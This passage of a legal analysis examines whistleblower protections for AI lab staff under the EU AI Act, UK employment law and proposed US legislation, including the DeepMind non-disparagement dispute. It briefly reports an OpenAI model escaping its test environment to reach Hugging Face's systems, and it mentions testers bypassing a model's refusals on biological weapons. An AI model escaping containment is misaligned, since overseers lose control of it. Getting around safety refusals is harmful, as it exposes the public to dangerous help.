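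The sample clause does not help the Paris researcher, but she has little need for it. She learned about the tests at work, the internal report gives her reasonable grounds for her belief, and inadequate testing is an alleged breach of Article 55. Under the directive, she can send the report if she reasonably considers it necessary to reveal the breach, and her confidentiality clause cannot make her liable for doing so. An agreement to arbitrate all disputes privately cannot remove her rights either. Koivula and Koch list two French bodies that could help her: the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority, and the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a coalition of 30 civil society organizations. The main legal risk is that French law may not fully implement the directive, in which case she would have to argue about the effect of Article 87.

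The San Francisco researcher can use the same tool, and the AI Office could investigate her report in the same way. But AIWI warns that a California-based employee will not receive the EU's protection from retaliation. Koivula and Koch explain that the protection applies only if European law governs the working relationship. In their view, this includes people working in the EU under a foreign contract and people working elsewhere under an EU contract, but the researcher is in neither group.

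American law does not protect her report either. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities, California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of violations of American law, and the federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. Her confidentiality clause therefore still binds her, and the company could dismiss or sue her if it discovered that she had sent the report. Reporting anonymously would reduce the risk of discovery, but the disclosure would still be unlawful.

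She may have two safer options. If the company also misled its investors about the tests, she could report that separately to the SEC, and AIWI notes that contacting the AI Office does not automatically forfeit the SEC's protection. If SB 53 covers her job, she could report to California's attorney general. Neither option would necessarily get the information to the AI Office.

Her colleague in Paris could do that. The directive covers information about other organizations a person has contact with through work, so the Paris researcher can report what the American parent company did. If the two of them normally exchange test results, the San Francisco researcher has not disclosed anything outside the company by sharing them. The directive also protects people who help a whistleblower, though she probably could not rely on this in California. Her colleague would also be the one taking the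 risk.

The San Francisco researcher could argue that the directive protects her as well. Its text does not expressly exclude people with foreign contracts, and a company that sells a model in Europe should arguably not be able to silence witnesses who work elsewhere. However, the directive defines "worker" by reference to EU rules on the free movement of workers, and her employer would probably sue in California, where a judge would normally apply the law named in the contract. The judge might still refuse, on public policy grounds, to punish someone for telling a regulator about an infringement. This also appears to be untested, and relying on it would be a considerable risk.

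The company would have some difficulty explaining why it needs to keep her silent. It could reasonably worry about a hazardous test report reaching a foreign government, but if it has signed the Code, it has already agreed to give the AI Office detailed descriptions of its model evaluations, including results, on request. The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the company hands over, and the tool gives employees a secure way to send documents. The restriction on her matters mainly if the company has left something out and the office does not know to ask for it.

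## AI safety institutes: Google DeepMind's UK contracts and the position in the United States

The EU AI Office enforces a law, so it has an obvious legal reason to receive reports from developers' staff. An AI safety institute may have no such reason, because it can test models without being a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Both governments created their institutes to study models that developers share voluntarily, not to enforce rules.

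An employee with a worrying test result might still prefer an institute to any regulator, because the institute's staff run similar tests and could judge whether the result is as bad as it looks. She may also know something they could not discover by testing, such as that the company gave them a weaker version of the model than the one it plans to release. But whistleblower laws usually protect only reports to legally recognized recipients, so reporting to the institute may be legally riskier than reporting to an agency that knows far less about AI.

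### The dispute at Google DeepMind

On November 3, 2026, the Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, were protesting against a non-disparagement clause in their employment contracts. Most of what is public about the clause comes from that report. The Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). The clause applied indefinitely after an employee left, according to Gajewski's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Neither its exact wording nor the number of people who signed it appears to be public.

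Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over Google's military work, which led UK colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One of the two, Sofia Liguori, had already described the clause to the BBC. In an extract posted in *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (BeauHD, 2026), she said that in principle she could not criticize Google "for the duration of my life". She spoke anyway, partly because she thought that "talking about facts is not criticizing". This reading is risky because a true statement can still disparage a company. She had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she said in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) that being sued by Google "is different".

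Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that one employee told the Post that the public often learns about AI's harms only from insiders. Another objection was about deterrence: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The SEC makes much the same argument when it penalizes companies for wording they have never enforced.

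Google told the Post that it does not enforce these restrictions against former employees and that it has removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new staff. Breese reports that an executive also told UK staff the same week that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. The staff want Google to change the older contracts, which it has not done.

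Somebody who joined DeepMind in 2023 therefore still has a lifetime ban in their contract, along with a promise that Google will not enforce it. English courts can hold a company to such a promise once somebody has relied on the promise, but the company can sometimes withdraw it for the future. The outcome would depend largely on the executive's exact words. Some former OpenAI staff faced a similar problem in 2024, when they received an email stating only that the company did "not intend to enforce" their agreements. Google could remove the doubt by deleting the clause.

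Both of Google's concessions apply only to former staff. The new contracts reportedly end the ban on disparaging the company when an employee leaves, so current staff apparently remain bound by it, regardless of when they joined.

The concessions also leave everyone's duty of confidentiality unchanged. Even if Google deleted the non-disparagement clause from every contract, a former employee would still need some other legal basis for showing AISI an unpublished test result. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* blurs the difference between non-disparagement and confidentiality by calling the clause an NDA that stops staff from sharing what they know about AI's dangers.

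### What UK law overrides

She may find that basis in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which overrides contract terms that would prevent what it calls protected disclosures. To make one, a worker must disclose the right kind of information to a permitted recipient.

The information qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several listed problems. These include a breach of a legal obligation and a likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger need not be unlawful, and a danger to one person is enough, whereas California's SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk. The Act applies wherever the problem occurs, so a London employee can report what her colleagues in California did.

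The tester whose company lawfully releases a model that helps with biological weapons therefore has a good argument that her finding qualifies. The company might reply that an attack is not "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a "likely" breach of a legal obligation meant a probable one, not just a possible one. But the Act requires only that somebody's safety is likely to be endangered, not that anybody is likely to be hurt. If a widely available model gives expert help in making a pathogen, people are arguably in danger before anyone tries to make one. No tribunal appears to have decided this question for an AI model.

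A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it. At a company with military customers, for example, an employee who learned classified details of a defence project could not rely on the Act to reveal them.

Section 43J makes any provision in an agreement between a worker and her employer void to the extent that it "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". This includes agreements to settle a legal claim. *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024) shows the same wording still in place in April 2024. The Act's definition of a worker includes people whose employment has ended, so Section 43J also limits DeepMind's lifetime ban. The section applies even if the contract has no carve-out or a badly drafted one. If a London contract contained the sample clause, which mentions only federal, state and local agencies, Section 43J would still apply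 to reports to British bodies.

Section 43J is weaker than the SEC's rule in other ways. It voids the offending part of a contract but sets no penalty for including it, so a company can leave the wording in place and lose only the power to enforce it. An employee who reads only the contract would not know that part of it is void. The section also applies only to terms that "preclude" a disclosure, and a notice clause like Activision Blizzard's arguably does not preclude one. The DeepMind employee's complaint of intimidation is therefore reasonable even if a tribunal would refuse to enforce the ban.

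The Act protects disclosures of information, so it also does little for criticism that discloses none. Liguori's opinion that Google's military work is shameful is harder to protect than an unpublished test result. Google's promise not to enforce the clause is most useful to people in her position.

Companies sometimes enforce contracts like these. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a memoir alleging misconduct at the company, now called Meta. Meta disputes the book and obtained an interim arbitration ruling, based on her severance agreement, that prevents her from discussing it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, she took legal advice before appearing at a British literary festival this year and then sat on stage in silence.

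### Is AISI a permitted recipient?

Section 43J makes a clause void only where it would prevent a protected disclosure, and whether a disclosure is protected depends on who receives it as well as what it contains. The Act makes it easy to report to an employer, or to a lawyer while seeking legal advice. The main route outside the company is to report to a "prescribed person", a body that the government has listed by order for particular subjects. To use this route, the worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and falls within the subjects listed for that body.

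AISI does not appear to be a prescribed person. A minister could add it by order, without a new Act of Parliament, and the list changes often, so anyone planning a report should check the current version. AISI is part of a government department, but the Act's separate route for reports to ministers does not cover Google's workers, because it applies only to workers whose employers are government appointees or bodies with government-appointed members.

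The tester could look for another body on the list. HSE's *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* confirms that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, can receive protected disclosures. HSE's remit includes some dangers that businesses create for the public. A leak from a biology laboratory would easily fall within that remit, but a stranger's misuse of a chatbot to make a pathogen would be hard to bring within it. Members of Parliament are prescribed persons too, but only for subjects that the list already assigns to another body.

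She could also write to AISI directly, under rules for disclosures to anybody else. She must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports internally or to a prescribed person.
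- No prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that evidence is likely to disappear if she tells her employer.
- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

The last condition is usually the easiest to prove. Suppose she emails her manager about the test result in March, the company does nothing, and she writes to AISI in April. To decide whether writing to AISI was reasonable, a tribunal would consider who received the report, how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing, how the company responded to her email and whether she followed its internal procedure. Her choice of AISI should count in her favour because it understands the subject and has experience of handling developers' secrets. Going to a newspaper would be much harder to justify.

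If the problem is "exceptionally serious", she does not have to meet any of the three conditions. Expert-level help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people seems to qualify. But she would find out whether a tribunal agreed only after she had sent the report and her employer had reacted to it.

So she can probably report to AISI lawfully, but she has to satisfy several tests that depend on a tribunal's judgment. An employee in Paris who reports a breach of the EU AI Act to the AI Office has a more straightforward right under European law.

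A developer could remove most of this uncertainty. Under Section 43C of the Act, a report made to somebody outside the company through a procedure the employer has authorized counts as a report to the employer. Reports to an employer face the fewest conditions, because the information has to qualify but the worker does not have to meet the additional tests for outside disclosures. If Google's whistleblowing procedure named AISI as a recipient, a London employee could send it a qualifying safety concern with nearly the same protection as if she had told her manager. Section 43J would then override any contrary term in her contract. Google told the BBC that it has dedicated channels for employees to raise concerns, so this would mean adding a recipient to an existing system.

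Outside evaluators might need separate protection. The Act treats some people supplied by another company as workers if they did not largely set their own terms, and it can treat the company where they work as their employer. A specialist placed at DeepMind by an agency for six months could well qualify. But Section 43J covers agreements between a worker and her employer, so it would not obviously cancel a confidentiality agreement between Google and an independent testing organization, or one that the organization's staff signed with Google directly.

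### The UK government's proposals on non-disclosure agreements

In late November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced changes that would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they choose, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The details were not yet clear from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report.

Parliament had already passed a narrower reform. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the Act will void any agreement that prevents a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. The government consulted on the details between April and July 2026. The change is due to take effect in September 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements. Thompsons, a law firm that represents trade union members, notes that the Act will not ban confidentiality clauses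 entirely.

Neither measure covers AI safety disclosures as such. The reforms would let a DeepMind employee talk about harassment she had suffered, but not disclose a dangerous test result. Burnham's proposal might help the victim of a crime involving an AI system, but not a tester who predicts a danger, because the tester is not a victim.

Wynn-Williams called for broader reform in a lecture that same week. She wanted the changes to apply to existing agreements and to protect people in the technology industry who have concerns about AI, arguing that "the people who know are on the inside". Retrospective changes would matter a great deal at DeepMind, where the dispute is about contracts that staff have already signed. But retrospective protection for victims of harassment would still not cover AI safety concerns. The government could help more with a smaller change, by making AISI a prescribed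 person for dangers from advanced AI models. Section 43J would then override existing contracts for reports to AISI, without any change to the law on non-disclosure agreements.

### CAISI and the sample clause

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it CAISI in 2025. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and does not appear to run a channel for reports from their staff. It is not clear that any newer federal body runs one either.

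Before SB 53 became law, LawAI recommended that a federal statute create a hotline or an office to receive reports of AI risks. It thought the best host would be an agency with experience of handling AI security information, and suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A single official channel could reassure developers about their trade secrets, and employees would not have to work out which office would understand their reports.

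CAISI could presumably read an employee's email even without a formal channel. If her contract contains the sample clause, the words "any other federal, state or local agency" cover CAISI. A report to an agency's office is a report to the agency, though an employer could argue that CAISI is only an office. The clause does not cover AISI, which is British.

A bigger problem is that the clause covers only information about "a possible violation of law". CAISI studies what models can do, and the most useful information about a model may have nothing to do with whether anybody broke the law. Suppose CAISI tests a model before release and finds that it refuses to help with biological weapons. An engineer in San Francisco knows that the company's own testers got around the refusals in ten minutes with a method CAISI did not try. CAISI would want to know this, but if the company can lawfully release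 the model, the engineer's information is not clearly covered. The clause's last words, "to the extent permitted by law", add the circularity problem.

The answer changes if the company lied. It is a federal crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. If the company told CAISI that nobody had gotten around the refusals, the engineer has evidence of a possible crime, and the sample clause lets her report it. If the company did not mention the method and had no duty to, her confidentiality obligation probably still applies under the clause, even though the danger to the public is the same.

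SB 53 might help if she is a covered employee and CAISI counts as "a federal authority", which is unclear.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would address more directly what employees can report. It would protect an employee who reports a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In both cases, the employee needs only a reasonable belief.

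*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public analysis of the bill of that name. Its publisher, AIWI, supports the bill but wants Congress to strengthen it. According to the paper, the bill would protect an employee who reports to a member or committee of Congress, the US attorney general, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague she believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. If her employer retaliated, she could seek reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation.

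The federal bill sets a much lower threshold of danger than SB 53. LawAI gives the example of a model that, after some coaxing, provides excellent instructions for making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. SB 53 probably does not cover this, because its list of weapons leaves out conventional explosives. The federal bill could cover it, and an employee would not have to estimate whether more than 50 people might die.

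*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this standard is familiar, since federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. That is right, but the standard still has limits. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and held that a danger does not count if it could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions. A developer would surely argue that a biological attack by an unknown user is speculative. An employee with test results would have a better answer to that than one with only a general fear about where AI is heading.

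Sayidali and colleagues also write that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, with New York the only exception. But Illinois is also an exception because of its general whistleblower law.

The words about failing to respond appropriately are harder to defend. Gitau and colleagues say this wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. An employee would have to show that the danger existed and that her company's response was inadequate, although the bill does not define an appropriate response. The developer in the explosives example could add a filter that blocks a few obvious requests and then argue that it had responded. The employee might know that the filter was useless, but she would have to risk her job on a court agreeing with her.

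This condition would be especially a problem for employees who give early warnings. Sayidali and colleagues discuss an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, and they imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government. If she spoke while her company was still deciding what to do, the company could say that it had not yet failed to respond.

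### How the bill treats contracts

Under the bill, an employee could not waive her rights by contract. Her employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against her for a protected disclosure, or use an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to keep her case out of court. These provisions would protect her better than the sample clause, because she would not have to rely on her employer's wording.

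But these protections mainly help a whistleblower after she has spoken. A developer could keep a confidentiality clause with no carve-out, as long as it did not enforce the clause against a protected report. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to add a ban on "impeding, restricting, or discouraging" protected activity, including through confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. They model it on SEC Rule 21F-17.

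The proposed ban is broader than the SEC's rule because it would cover discouraging a report as well as impeding one. Commissioner Peirce's main objection in the Activision Blizzard case was that the SEC's rule prohibits only impeding. Under the ban, a company could no longer defend a notice clause by pointing out that it left people free to speak. But the ban could also create the problem Peirce warned about, because many ordinary things discourage reports. Congress could avoid this by naming the terms it has in mind, such as notice clauses, award waivers and statements that the employee has made no report.

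Gitau and colleagues also want penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for individuals and up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for organizations. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million per violation. The SEC mostly charged $9,750 per agreement in its September 2024 settlements. If these penalties also applied to contract wording, developers would have a strong reason to correct their templates before anyone complained.

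Some of their other amendments address pressures common at AI developers. The bill's remedies do not expressly include equity, which can be worth far more to a senior researcher than her salary, and the bill does not mention threats to an employee's visa. Gitau and colleagues would add both, and would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. They would also protect public disclosures when other reporting had failed, was futile or would come too late to prevent serious harm. This last change is the closest to what DeepMind's staff want, since they are asking to speak to the public as well as to officials.

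### Which gaps the bill would close

The table compares the bill as Grassley introduced it with the version that Gitau and colleagues propose. The entries on CAISI and AISI are inferences from the list of permitted recipients.

| Obstacle to a report | Bill as introduced | With the proposed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The danger breaks no law | Removed, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Removed |
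| The company broke only a state AI law, such as SB 53 | Remains, unless there is also a substantial and specific danger | Removed |
| The employee wants to report to CAISI | Unclear | Unclear |
| The employee wants to report to AISI | Remains | Probably remains |
| The tester works for an outside evaluation organization | Remains for most | Removed for those with access under a written agreement |
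| The contract discourages reports but the employer has not enforced it | Remains | Removed |

Outside evaluators would gain the most from the amendments. The bill covers independent contractors, but a researcher employed by a testing organization has no contract with the developer. Many of these organizations test models through unpaid partnerships, which makes it even harder to call their staff the developer's contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who receives access from a developer, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They point out that Congress has already protected employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, who also learn of wrongdoing while working on someone else's project.

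The bill's omission of CAISI is more surprising. CAISI is a federal body but not obviously a "regulatory or law enforcement agency", so the bill might not protect an employee who sent it a test result. She could send the result to a member of Congress with much less legal doubt, but the member's office would probably need help from a body like CAISI to interpret it. Congress could fix this by naming CAISI in the bill or by protecting reports to any federal agency.

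The bill may have its best chance of passing as part of another bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, but Gitau and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the later article, say the original bill already covers them. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals as of early December 2026.
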